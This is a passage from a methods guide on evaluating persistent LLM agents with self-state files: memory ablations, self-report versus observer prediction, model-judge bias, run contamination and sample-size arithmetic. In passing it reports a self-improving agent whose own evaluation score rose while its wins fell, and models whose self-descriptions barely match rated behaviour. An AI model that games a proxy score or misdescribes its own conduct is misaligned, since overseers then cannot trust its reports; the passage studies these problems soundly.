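The memories might still have improved the agent's choices if the newly legal moves came mostly in positions where a good move is hard to find. Ban and colleagues tested this for the two memories from one opponent by counting only positions where the agent made a legal move both with and without memory. With the memory built from full lists of moves, 39 choices on the larger set became acceptable and 58 stopped being acceptable. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of harm and does not support a hidden improvement.

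Whether Reflexion failed depends on what someone claims it does. Making fewer illegal moves is a useful improvement for an agent that has to follow rules, but the overall score alone would have seemed to show that the agent had learned to choose better moves.

#### Voyager and DGM

Voyager passed the third test. Compared with its first-round skills, the full system gained 459 acceptable moves on the larger set and lost 73. It then played 20 games against the strongest opponent, reaching a winning position in each but losing them all. Its script first checked whether the opponent could win and, if so, blocked one of the winning points, so it never reached the check for its own win. Removing a skill that created attacks led to 20 wins. The 20 games followed only four sequences of moves, so they are not 20 independent results, but the cause is clear from the code.

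DGM's third version chose acceptable moves in 70.5% of the positions and won 19 of 20 games, which Ban and colleagues count as a capability. The next two accepted versions on its main line stopped choosing acceptable moves in some positions and did not start choosing them in any others. The one after that played almost identically. The last version won no games. DGM's own evaluation score did not reflect part of this decline because it rewarded longer games, rising from 347.0 to 357.8 while wins fell from 19 to 9.

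DGM also shows that scores for individual moves can be poor predictors of game results. Its starting strategy chose acceptable moves in 48.7% of positions and won all 20 games, while its first revision scored 78.6%, the highest of any version, and lost all 20. Because the starting strategy had already won every game, the third version's capability didn't include winning more games.

Ban and colleagues leave repeated runs and other base models to later work, so their results show that these particular agents failed in three different ways, but not how often such agents fail. The method also needs a task with a clear rule for good choices. For the weather agent, a program can check whether the agent messaged the user before its first edit, but it can't easily decide whether the agent's question was sensible.

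### Self-reports and an outside observer

An agent whose file contains "I ask before I change code" can correctly describe itself as an agent that asks. This takes no special self-knowledge, because anyone with the file could give the same description. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of self-knowledge to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept and asking whether they have a fever.

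Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar problem in people in *Telling more than we can know* (1977), which reviewed experiments where people confidently gave wrong reasons for their own behaviour. Shoppers comparing articles of clothing laid out in a row tended to choose the one on the right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that position mattered. In another experiment, outsiders guessed which word lists would influence people's answers. Their guesses didn't match the real influences, but did match what the participants believed had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that both groups relied on the same common theories about why people do things.

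The same control works for a persistent agent. The experimenter asks the agent to predict what it will do in a set of probes, then gives the agent's file to a different model and asks it to predict what the agent will do. The experimenter scores both sets of predictions against the agent's later behaviour. The agent must not store its predictions, because it might then carry them out.

If the weather agent predicts 75% of its choices correctly and the observer 74%, the file probably explains the agent's accuracy. The experimenter should also report how often the most common choice occurs. If the agent asks a question in 75% of probes, both could have scored about the same by always predicting that it would ask one. Their similar scores would then show only that neither predicts the agent's choices better than this baseline.

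A second observer should use the agent's own model, with the same file introduced as somebody else's. This observer may predict the agent well because it shares the agent's default habits. If it predicts as well as the agent does while the different model does worse, the advantage comes from sharing a model rather than from having taken part in the agent's episodes.

Song and colleagues used this kind of control to test whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low. Models nearly always answered "high" after an instruction to write a crazy sentence and "low" after an instruction to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged the temperature behind their own sentences no more accurately than other models given the same sentence and instruction. Neither did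 better than chance, so this was another tie in which neither could identify the right answer.

Evidence on whether models have any special access to themselves is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that each was as predictable to the other as to itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families. That could be because models understand similar models better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model can predict its own answer by working out what it would say, without observing its own processing. Even if models have special access to themselves, it would come from the model and not from the agent's history.

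#### Descriptions and behaviour

Models without a self-state often describe themselves inaccurately. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. Contreras grouped the answers into five traits, then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests on the same traits.

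The models' answers were stable but barely related to the ratings. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For caution, which the raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below average in caution, while people rated it far above average. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that stable self-descriptions don't consistently predict behaviour, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found negative relations for several traits.

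An agent with an accurate file might do much better. Still, the models' stable answers are a warning that an agent could describe itself the same way for forty episodes without ever behaving as it says.

#### Testing self-knowledge through choices

An experimenter can also test an agent's self-knowledge without asking it to describe itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts tests designed for animals. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate answers questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. A model that can predict its own errors should pass on the questions it would get wrong.

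A model could also choose which questions to answer by recognising those that look difficult to everyone. Ackerman controlled for length, subject and other visible signs of difficulty, then measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. The highest correlation across 17 models was about 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets of questions.

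In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the original. Models also change answers by chance, so Ackerman compared how often they did so in the game with how often they did so when told that the first answer had been lost. In a 2026 presentation of the results, Ackerman reports that only three models, all from OpenAI, succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that other strategies, such as choosing more randomly, couldn't explain.

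The Delegate Game would suit the weather agent well. The agent could either repair a test itself or pass it to a colleague who succeeds 60% of the time. The experimenter would separately have copies of the agent attempt every repair to find out which ones it can do. If the agent with its own file hands over the right repairs more often than the baseline does, its record has made it better at judging its limits. An arm with impersonal notes would test whether a plain list of past failures works as well.

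### Human and model judges

Some behaviour, such as tact, has to be scored by a judge. The judge shouldn't know which arm a reply came from, but a persistent agent often reveals this with phrases such as "as I learned in episode 11". The experimenter can remove these phrases using the same written rules for every arm, then ask someone outside the study to guess which arm each reply came from. If the guesses are better than chance, the replies still contain clues. Having a model rewrite the replies would hide more clues, but it might change the tact or caution the judge is supposed to rate.

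If the measure is whether the agent uses an earlier promise, deleting every mention of the promise also deletes the behaviour being measured. In that case it is better to score an action, such as which time zone the agent used, and leave out its explanation.

Model judges can rate thousands of replies, but they have known biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises evidence that they prefer longer answers more strongly than people do and favour their own outputs. Rich formatting and fake references influence both model judges and people. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated with its word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Persistent agents may write longer and more reflective replies, so a judge could prefer them for reasons unrelated to the quality being scored.

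*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias using pairs of answers in which the better one is known. It subtracts the judge's accuracy when the shorter answer is better from its accuracy when the longer answer is better. A result near zero means length has little influence. To test for bias toward reflective wording, the experimenter could borrow a method from *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which attach irrelevant labels to answers and check whether the verdict changes. Adding "I have thought about my earlier mistakes" to copies of baseline replies, without changing anything else, would show how many points the sentence adds to the score.

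#### Agreement with people

Before relying on a model judge, the experimenter has people code a random sample of replies from every arm. Simple agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. If an agent asks a question in 10% of replies, a judge that never detects a question agrees with a perfect human coder 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) / ( 1 − chance agreement )

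Chance agreement here is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Human coders need to be checked against each other in the same way. A low kappa may mean that the scoring rule is unclear, as when the Paul study's coders disagreed about answers that mentioned two identities.

Scoring errors do more damage when their rates differ between arms. Suppose the model asks a question in 35% of replies in both arms. The judge detects 90% of these questions, but also wrongly finds one in 10% of baseline replies without a question and 25% of persistent replies without a question, perhaps because reflective remarks sound like requests for advice. The measured rates would then be 38% and 48%, even though the true rates are equal. The experimenter should therefore compare the judge's labels with human labels separately in each arm.

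Using several model judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Contreras used three, none of which rated models from its own company. The models' self-reports of responsiveness (how well a model adapts and engages) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. With 25 models, the difference is suggestive at best, but it is a good reason not to use model judges as the only check on what models write about themselves.

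### A scoring plan for two tasks

The technical task below continues the weather agent's story. The social task involves an invented agent that arranges shifts for volunteers at a food bank. In an early episode, it told one volunteer that another was absent because of illness, and the absent volunteer complained.

| | Technical task | Social task |
|---|---|---|
| Main probe | Change a unit conversion that two modules share, with an unclear specification | A volunteer asks why someone else has swapped shifts, and the agent's messages mention a court date |
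| Probe where caution is pointless | Correct a spelling mistake in a comment | A volunteer asks when their own next shift is |
| Main score | A program checks whether the agent asked before its first edit | Two people who don't know the arm record whether the reply reveals the reason |
| Score for results | Hidden tests pass after the user answers any question | Every shift has a volunteer, and the person who asked gets a usable answer |
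| Secondary score | Number of unnecessary questions | Tact on a scale of 1 to 5, rated by three people |
| Self-report | The agent predicts whether it will ask, and an observer with its file does the same | The agent predicts whether it will reveal the reason, and an observer with its file does the same |

In the social task, the prompt for every arm has to include the court date. Otherwise the stateless baseline would protect the secret only because the date was missing from its prompt. The self-state should describe the complaint about the illness but never mention court dates or shift swaps.

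The experimenter chooses the main score before the first run and decides how much pointless caution would cancel a gain. For example, the weather agent's extra questions about shared code might count as a benefit only if questions about spelling rise by less than 5 percentage points and the hidden tests pass at least as often. A model judge could rate tact in the remaining replies once its ratings agree with people's in every arm. Two people should still decide whether each reply reveals the secret, because a word search can easily miss a hint such as "he has a legal matter".

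## Checking that the runs tested what they were meant to test

A software fault can create or hide a difference between two arms, even if the tasks and scoring are good. For example, if the weather agent's program never loads SELF.md, both arms are stateless and any gap between them comes from something else, but the table of results will still look normal.

In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) describe four such faults in their own work. Their system has several agents cooperate to answer a question, then saves a trace of their reasoning. When a later question is similar enough, the system adds the saved trace to the prompt. They tested this memory with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. One arm could save and retrieve traces, and the other could do neither. Each arm answered 100 questions from each of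 eight datasets, ranging from questions about long documents to graduate-level multiple choice.

The average score was 0.015 higher with memory, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.046). There was therefore no clear benefit, and an average gain of more than about 0.046 is unlikely.

### A test with almost nothing to remember

Son and colleagues argue that their experiment could hardly have produced a different result. Each question comes with its own evidence, so what the system learns from one question isn't meant to help with another. A saved trace of the same question would help, but only by leaking an earlier answer. To prevent this, they had to clear the store before each arm, which left only traces from other questions in the same run.

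They checked how often those traces could have reached a prompt by applying the software's retrieval rule to six of the datasets. The rule could have returned a trace for only 24% of the questions, ranging from none in HotpotQA to 86% in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Some matches came only from instructions that every question in a dataset shared. If memory had raised the score by 10 points wherever it returned a trace, the average would have risen by only 2.4 points, well inside the interval.

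On the questions where memory could return something, the score changed by −0.012 (−0.073 to 0.046). Son and colleagues consider this group of questions too small to show whether memory works. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help much, though, because memory would still retrieve traces about other questions.

They conclude that a memory benefit on a benchmark of independent questions is more likely to be an error than a real effect. That is reasonable when the memory holds saved answers, but too strong when the agent writes general lessons. For example, the habit of running all the tests could help the weather agent with two otherwise unrelated tasks.

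Tasks can also be too easy to show a benefit. *AURA* (2026) removed the memory of a simulated agent doing routine activities. One accuracy score fell by 0.017 and another rose by 0.026, both within the scoring uncertainty of about 0.03. An agent doesn't need a memory to pass a sensible check on routine behaviour such as sleeping at home at six in the morning. The pilot for finding tasks that are too hard runs the baseline with and without the necessary fact, so it would also detect tasks that are too easy.

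### The component has to run

In every memory ablation that Son and colleagues had run before this one, the system saved traces but never read them, so both arms ran without memory. A switch for turning memory off also had no effect, because it was in the program sending the requests and the agent ran on a server. Another component, meant to reorder search results, failed on every request and left the order unchanged. In each case, the programmers had designed the software to keep running after a failure, so nothing looked wrong.

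Their remedy is to add a counter for every component that the experiment makes a claim about, include the count in the run's summary, and fail the run if any count is zero. They also send one live query with memory on and one with it off. The first must trigger retrieval and the second must not. The memory-off query isn't enough by itself, because a disconnected store also returns nothing.

To check that a self-state reached the model, the software should count the prompts that contain its text, not the times it opens the file. Paul's persona file was intact on disk, but the software left it out of every turn after the first.

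Prompt length can also help show whether a run tested what it was meant to. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) removed parts of a memory system one at a time and reported the average size of the final prompt. Removing the topic component cut the prompt from 18,570 tokens to 4,670, but removing the links between memories cut it only to 18,560. The links may have changed which text the agent retrieved, but they evidently added little text. A researcher who sees such a small change should read some of the prompts before concluding that links don't help.

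### The runs have to be independent

The store held 48,915 traces for 2,856 questions, or about 17 per question, because Son and colleagues had run many questions repeatedly. When they checked one run of 100 questions, all 100 already had a trace in the store, so the system had been retrieving its own earlier answers.

This kind of contamination leaves a pattern, since each repeat has more old answers to draw on. On a dataset called MuSiQue, they had six groups of two or three supposedly identical runs, and in every group each run scored higher than the one before. If the order made no difference, the probability of this would be

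(1/2)³ × (1/6)³ = 1/1728

or about 0.0006. A second dataset, whose questions have fewer names in common, showed the pattern in only one of four groups. Clearing the traces between runs lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228. Few people look for a fault in a result that is better than it should be, which makes this one easy to miss.

The experimenter searches the store before the run starts to check whether any test questions have leaked into it. This is harder with a persistent agent, which is supposed to keep its past. The weather agent's store should still contain the user's request for UTC, but not the rainfall export used as the probe or an answer from an earlier trial of it. The search should compare meanings as well as words, since the agent may have paraphrased the probe in a reflection. The experimenter should search the baseline's folder in the same way, in case another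 arm left files there.

### Only the named factor may vary

Son and colleagues first turned memory off with a switch that also moved the agent from a server to a local process and changed its source of evidence and supporting software. Their most striking false result was an apparent 37-point gain in accuracy from memory on MMLU-Pro. Only one arm used a repaired version of the step that extracts the letter of the chosen answer. When both arms used the same version, the gain was one point.

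They recommend comparing the complete requests from the two arms, which should differ in exactly one field. For the weather agent, the assembled prompts should match except in the block that holds the self-state. However, comparing requests may not reveal a fault in the code that handles replies, which seems to have caused the 37-point error. The experimenter can test for such a fault by passing the same saved replies through each arm's scoring code and checking that the scores agree.

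Comparing the two arms' requests also can't show whether the time of each run affected the results. The arm with memory ran first on all eight datasets. It gave up on one question after three attempts, while the arm without memory gave up on 20. These questions counted as zero, and excluding them reduces the overall gain from 0.015 to 0.003. Because the order never varied, we can't tell whether the second arm gave up more often because it lacked memory or because it ran later.

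In a ninth dataset, a server outage near the end of the arm without memory prevented 17 questions from reaching the system. Memory appeared to raise the score by 0.071, but the difference was −0.006 without those questions. Son and colleagues left this dataset out of the average because it overlapped with three others. If they had included it, the overall interval would have run from 0.001 to 0.065, and the outage would have made memory appear to have a statistically significant benefit.

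Computing limits can also change scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on a set of programming tasks when the test software removed its limits on computing resources. The extra resources prevented crashes and let the agent try approaches that need a lot of memory. Anthropic has also noticed that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this. A persistent agent may reach a time limit sooner than the baseline because its prompts are longer and it makes extra calls for reflection.

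Sometimes several parts are too entangled to remove separately. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) removed three controls on what a persistent agent takes into its memory, and draws a conclusion only about their combined effect. *AgenticSTS* (2026) also acknowledges that two neighbouring arms in its five-arm comparison differ in several features of the prompt. Such experiments can support a claim about the parts together, though this is less informative than a claim about one part.

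### The effect has to exceed the variation between runs

Son and colleagues compared old runs with identical settings and found that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on each of two datasets, so a single score could easily be 0.09 or 0.10 away from the average. Every difference they had been ready to report between their system and competing systems was smaller than that. They had earlier estimated the uncertainty by resampling the questions within one run, which ignores variation between runs and made the uncertainty look half as large as it was.

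Much of this variation seems to have come from the contaminated store. After the researchers began clearing it, four repeats on each dataset had standard deviations of only 0.003 and 0.007. Experimenters should therefore measure the noise again after fixing other faults, because an old estimate could lead them to dismiss a real effect or do more runs than they need.

All of this evidence comes from one team and one system, so it doesn't show how common these faults are elsewhere. The noise estimates come from groups of two to four runs. Son and colleagues point out that their corrections raised some scores and lowered others, which makes it less likely that they were adjusting the system towards a result they wanted, but they may still have missed some faults.

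They report a difference on HotpotQA that is hard to explain. Memory could not have returned a trace from any earlier question, yet the largest model call used 0.32 MiB more working memory with memory on, equivalent to about 33 extra tokens, and the interval excludes zero. Perhaps the system retrieved traces it had just written for the same question, or the arms still differed in some other way. Printing the two prompts side by side would probably show the cause.

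### A checklist in working order

The table applies these checks to the weather agent, in the order in which the experimenter needs them.

| Stage | Check | Stop and investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | Pin the model version and record every setting | A reply reports a different version |
| Pilot | Log each read and write of SELF.md and each prompt that contains it | The persistent arm's count is zero, or the baseline's is above zero |
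| Pilot | Compare the arms' assembled prompts, and score the same saved replies with each arm's code | The prompts differ outside the self-state, or the scores disagree |
| After the pilot | Write down predictions and rules for exclusions | Two people reading the rules would exclude different runs |
| Main runs | Rotate which arm runs first | Failures or delays are concentrated in one arm |
| Before the probes | Search the store and folders for the probes and any earlier answers | The search finds a close match |
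| Each probe | Copy the agent's state and stop the copy from saving anything | The stored files change during the probe |
| Whole experiment | Repeat entire agent histories | An arm has only one history |

The checks can fail silently too. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* had barriers to keep its memory writer from seeing later tasks, and tested them by planting each defect and requiring the check to detect it. The weather agent's experimenter could put a reworded probe into a copy of SELF.md and see whether the search finds it.

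#### Copying and freezing the state

Freezing the state ensures that every probe starts from the same material. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* wrote all its memories before choosing which tasks to pair them with, then recorded a hash of them, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one letter is edited. *AgenticSTS* also recorded a hash of its stores and disabled writing in all five arms. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, all arms used the same frozen memory and differed only in which parts of it the agent could access, so no arm could store anything the others didn't.

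The copy has to include more than the self-state file. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) tested a biomedical research agent that had to decide which laboratory tests to run. Reading a file of faulty predictions changed 39 of the agent's decisions. Replacing the file afterwards corrected none of them, but restoring everything saved before the agent read the file corrected all 39. This included the visible conversation, the variables in the agent's tools and the files it had derived from the predictions. For the weather agent, a complete copy would contain SELF.md, the session so far, the working folder and anything its tools hold in memory.

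#### Repeating whole histories in different task orders

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two memory methods on web browser tasks, with three complete runs of each. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs when the agent had memory than when it didn't. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but the extra variation has a plausible cause. When a map site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right, so the agent saved the method. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent retrieved the method in later tasks. Measuring how often such accidents happen requires new runs in which the agent builds its memory from scratch.

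The order of the tasks also mattered. One of the methods scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory in the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but 4.5 points below it in shuffled orders. The 1.5-point gain wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers tried only two shuffled orders, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, a result from one fixed order may be due to that order as much as to the memory.

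Other systems are less sensitive to task order. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), in which a model predicts what will happen next in an agent's task, tried three task orders. The stateless baseline's accuracy varied by at most 1.6 points. With memory, accuracy on household tasks ranged from 38.0% to 42.4%, but the best memory arm beat the baseline in every order. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points on similar tasks and the model's random sampling contributed 1.1, so repeating one order many times would miss the larger source of variation.

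It is sensible to give both arms in a pair the same task order and to use a new order for each pair. The persistent arm should run first in half the pairs, preferably on several different days.

Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeat runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. The score for the same model and software varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis calls for about nine runs to detect a two-point gain.

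#### Predictions and exclusions

An experimenter can easily keep trying prompts and models until the expected result appears. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which varied the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers, among other things, results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Someone could have chosen three models that agreed and presented their results as a robust finding.

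Vaccaro provides a template for a public plan that researchers write before collecting data. The plan includes the exact model version, the date of access, the exact wording of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test, and the number of prompts and models tried in the pilot. For a persistent agent, it should also include the starting self-state, the reflection instruction, the task orders and the episode at which the probes begin.

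Exclusion rules need particular care because failures can be more common in one arm than another, as they were for Son and colleagues, who scored failures as zero. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* instead reran replies that the software had cut short, because scoring them as zero would have made some memories look harmful. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests deciding in advance what counts as an invalid output and rerunning any such output, for example once with identical settings, before dropping it.

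How to treat a failed run depends on what caused the failure. An outage has nothing to do with the self-state, so the experimenter should rerun the affected episodes in both arms. If the weather agent runs out of time because its file has grown too long, that failure is an effect of persistence and should count against it. When the cause is unclear, the experimenter can report the result both with and without the failed runs.

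*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* also proposes committing to run the decisive test on a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody can have adjusted the prompts to suit it. The experimenter states in the plan which future releases would qualify. The drawback for the weather agent is that a new model might behave differently from the old one, so a failed prediction wouldn't show that the pilot result was wrong for the old model.

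## A worked example: sample size, analysis and reading the results

The experiment and results in this example are invented. Twelve copies of the weather agent each complete 30 sessions, and each session consists of one task followed by a reflection. The experimenter wants to know whether the self-states the agents build up improve their decisions, and whether any improvement depends on the agents' own pasts or on continuing to rewrite the self-states.

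### The probes and the six arms

Before session 1, the experimenter writes 60 probes, each a request to change something in the weather library. An agent can begin by asking the user, running all the tests, inspecting the data or editing the code. Each is the right first action in 15 probes, so an agent that always began the same way would score 25%. A program checks the first action in each run's log against an answer key.

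| Arm | What the prompt contains in place of the self-state | Separate histories |
|---|---|---|
| No state | Nothing | None |
| Neutral text | The pottery museum | None |
| Fixed instruction | The pottery museum, plus "Before changing anything, decide whether to ask, test or check the data" | None |
| Another agent's state | The files of 12 train-timetable agents after session 30 | 12 |
| Own state, frozen | The files of the 12 weather agents as they stood after session 10 | 12 |
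| Own state, still updating | The files of the same 12 weather agents after session 30 | 12 |

The frozen agents can skip the last 20 sessions. Their files wouldn't change, and every probe starts from a fresh copy of the same folder, so by the replay argument those sessions couldn't affect their answers.

Each arm produces 12 answers to each probe, one per file in arms that have 12 files. This gives 720 answers per arm and 4,320 in total, collected after the weather and timetable agents have completed 720 sessions of ordinary work.

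### Why 1,000 answers can be a single observation

The hypothesis is about agents that keep a self-state in general, so testing it requires several copies of the weather agent, each of which would write different lessons in its file. Running a single copy for 30 sessions and then asking it each probe 17 times would take much less compute and give about 1,000 answers. Those answers would measure the effect of that copy's file very precisely, but they would not show how much the files of other copies would differ.

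*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computer engineers, gives the same warning about simulated networks. A million data packets from one simulation run are "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Treating the packets as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it makes the results look far more certain than they are. If the experimenter compared two agents with 1,000 answers each and treated all the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference would appear to be 2.2 percentage points, but with the values used below it is about 8.9.

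### The standard error, step by step

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured difference and the true one. For two arms that both have histories, its square is approximately

SE² = [ 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/m + t² ] / S + 2h²/L

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| p | Typical success rate | 0.4 |
| r | Share of the variance in answers that lies between probes | 0.4 |
| m | Runs per probe in each arm | 12 |
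| t | Standard deviation of the effect from probe to probe | 0.15 |
| S | Number of probes | 60 |
| h | Standard deviation of the average score from history to history | 0.06 |
| L | Histories per arm | 12 |

An answer is either right or wrong, so its variance is p(1 − p), or 0.24, where p is the probability of a right answer. Differences in difficulty between probes account for 40% of this variance. Both arms answer the same probes, so this part cancels when we subtract one arm's score from the other's. The other 60%, or 0.144, is variation between runs of the same probe. Averaging 12 runs in each arm divides it by 12, and subtracting the two averages adds their variances, so the variance of the difference on one probe is 2 × 0.144 / 12 = 0.024.

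The self-state may also help on some probes and not on others. With t at 15 points, this adds 0.15² = 0.0225. More runs of the same probes can't reduce this part, because it comes from the choice of probes. The two parts add up to 0.0465 for one probe, or 0.0465/60 = 0.000775 for the average of 60.

Finally, some histories produce better files than others. The variance between histories is 0.06² = 0.0036. Each arm averages over 12 histories, so the two arms together contribute 2 × 0.0036 / 12 = 0.0006. The total variance is 0.001375, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.037, or 3.7 points.

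A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the experiment to detect an effect 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. With a standard error of 3.7 points, the smallest effect the experiment would probably detect is therefore about 10 points. With one history per arm, the last term of the formula grows from 0.0006 to 0.0072, which raises the standard error to 8.9 points and the smallest detectable effect to 25.

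| Probes | Runs per probe and arm | Histories per arm | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 1 | 8.9 points | 25 points |
| 60 | 1,000 | 1 | 8.7 | 24 |
| 60 | 12 | 4 | 5.1 | 14 |
| 60 | 12 | 12 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 60 | 28 | 28 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 240 | 12 | 12 | 2.8 | 8 |

With one history, increasing the runs per probe from 12 to 1,000 hardly helps. With 12 histories, either writing four times as many probes or increasing the number of histories to 28 reaches 8 points, so the choice depends on whether adding probes or sessions takes more resources. Psychologists face a similar choice between testing more people and giving each person more trials. *How Many Participants?* compared reaction-time designs with the same total number of trials. For three of four word-recognition effects, the standard error tended to be larger when fewer people did more trials each.

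*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula, without the term for histories, for comparing two language models. The models in that paper carry nothing from one question to the next, so they have no histories that could vary. A sample-size calculator built for ordinary model evaluations will therefore give too small a sample size for persistent agents.

The formula also makes a single history look slightly better than it is. A file might be unusually good on probes about rounding and poor on probes about dates. Such quirks average out along with the other noise when 12 files answer each probe once, but not when one file answers all 12 times.

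### Choosing values before there are any results

A short pilot can estimate p and r, because it only needs repeated answers to the same probes. The value of 0.4 for r matches the clustering in the study of the repair agent. *Unsatz* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover scientific laws, found values of 0.66 and 0.69 for two agents that it ran three times on each of 80 simulated worlds. A higher r would make the paired comparison here only slightly more precise. At 0.67, the standard error would be 3.5 points instead of 3.7.

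The spread between histories matters more and is harder to estimate, because each observation requires a complete run of the agent. A few studies give an idea of its size. In Ye and colleagues' study of browser agents, the standard deviation of the success rate across three identical runs was between 1.0 and 4.3 points, depending on the website and the memory method. The best and worst runs were up to 10.4 points apart. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that learn from use, ran two versions of an agent three times each. The average gain from learning was 0.13 for one and 0.15 for the other, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06. *M⋆* (2026) evolved a memory program five separate times for each of three benchmarks, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.023 to 0.042.

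These figures make 6 points look cautious, especially since they include ordinary sampling noise. But a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, and the true value could easily be twice as large. Using one history is a poor design whether h is 3 points or 10. If h were 3, the standard error would be 3.0 points with 12 histories and 5.1 with one, and if h were 10, it would be 4.9 and 14.4.

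After the experiment, the 12 files provide a better estimate of h. Each file is scored on only 60 probes, so sampling noise alone would make the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. If h is 6, the observed standard deviation should be about 7.7. The experimenter has to subtract the noise variance from the observed variance before using the result to plan another study.

The number of independent probes can also be smaller than the total. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asked models about 30 situations in six wordings each. Answers to different wordings of one situation are related, so the paper counts 30 independent questions, not 180. If the 60 weather probes were ten situations in six wordings each, the standard error would be about 5.7 points.

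### Analysing the answers

Before comparing different arms, the experimenter can compare an arm with itself by splitting the no-state arm's 12 runs per probe into two sets of six. The true difference between the sets is zero, so the measured difference should usually be within 5 or 6 points of zero. Kaplan ran this check on 40 versions of two small models. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 versions, as expected by chance. A much higher share would suggest a fault, such as a change in the model between batches.

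#### Comparing the arms probe by probe

In a paired analysis, the experimenter subtracts the plain model's success rate from the weather agents' on each probe, then averages the 60 differences. If the weather agents begin correctly in 9 of 12 runs on one probe and the plain model in 5 of 12, that probe contributes a difference of 33 percentage points. If each arm had its own 60 probes, one set might be easier than the other, and this would raise the standard error from 3.7 points to about 6.5.

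*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how the choice of analysis changes the smallest difference that can be detected on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, an unpaired test needs a gap of 11 percentage points to find a significant difference. A paired test needs 8, and 2 to 4 are enough if the experimenter also averages the scores of many answers to each problem. Averaging removes the noise in the answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

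Reading the list of differences also helps, because a few large ones can produce most of a lead. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, and one task contributed an advantage of 0.300. With repeated runs, the lead fell to 0.0035 and its interval included zero. If two or three probes account for most of the weather agent's lead, the experimenter should also report the result without them.

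#### Resampling probes and histories

An experimenter can estimate the uncertainty directly from the data with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis many times on random redraws of the same data. Here the probes and the histories are both samples from something larger, so the program has to redraw both:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    probes = draw 60 of the 60 probes, allowing repeats
    own    = draw 12 of the 12 weather histories, allowing repeats
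    other  = draw 12 of the 12 timetable histories, allowing repeats
    record the mean score of own on probes
           minus the mean score of other on probes
sort the 10,000 differences
95% interval = from the 250th to the 9,750th
```

The program draws the same histories for the frozen and updating arms because each pair of files shares its first ten sessions. This makes the comparison between the two arms somewhat more precise than the formula suggests.

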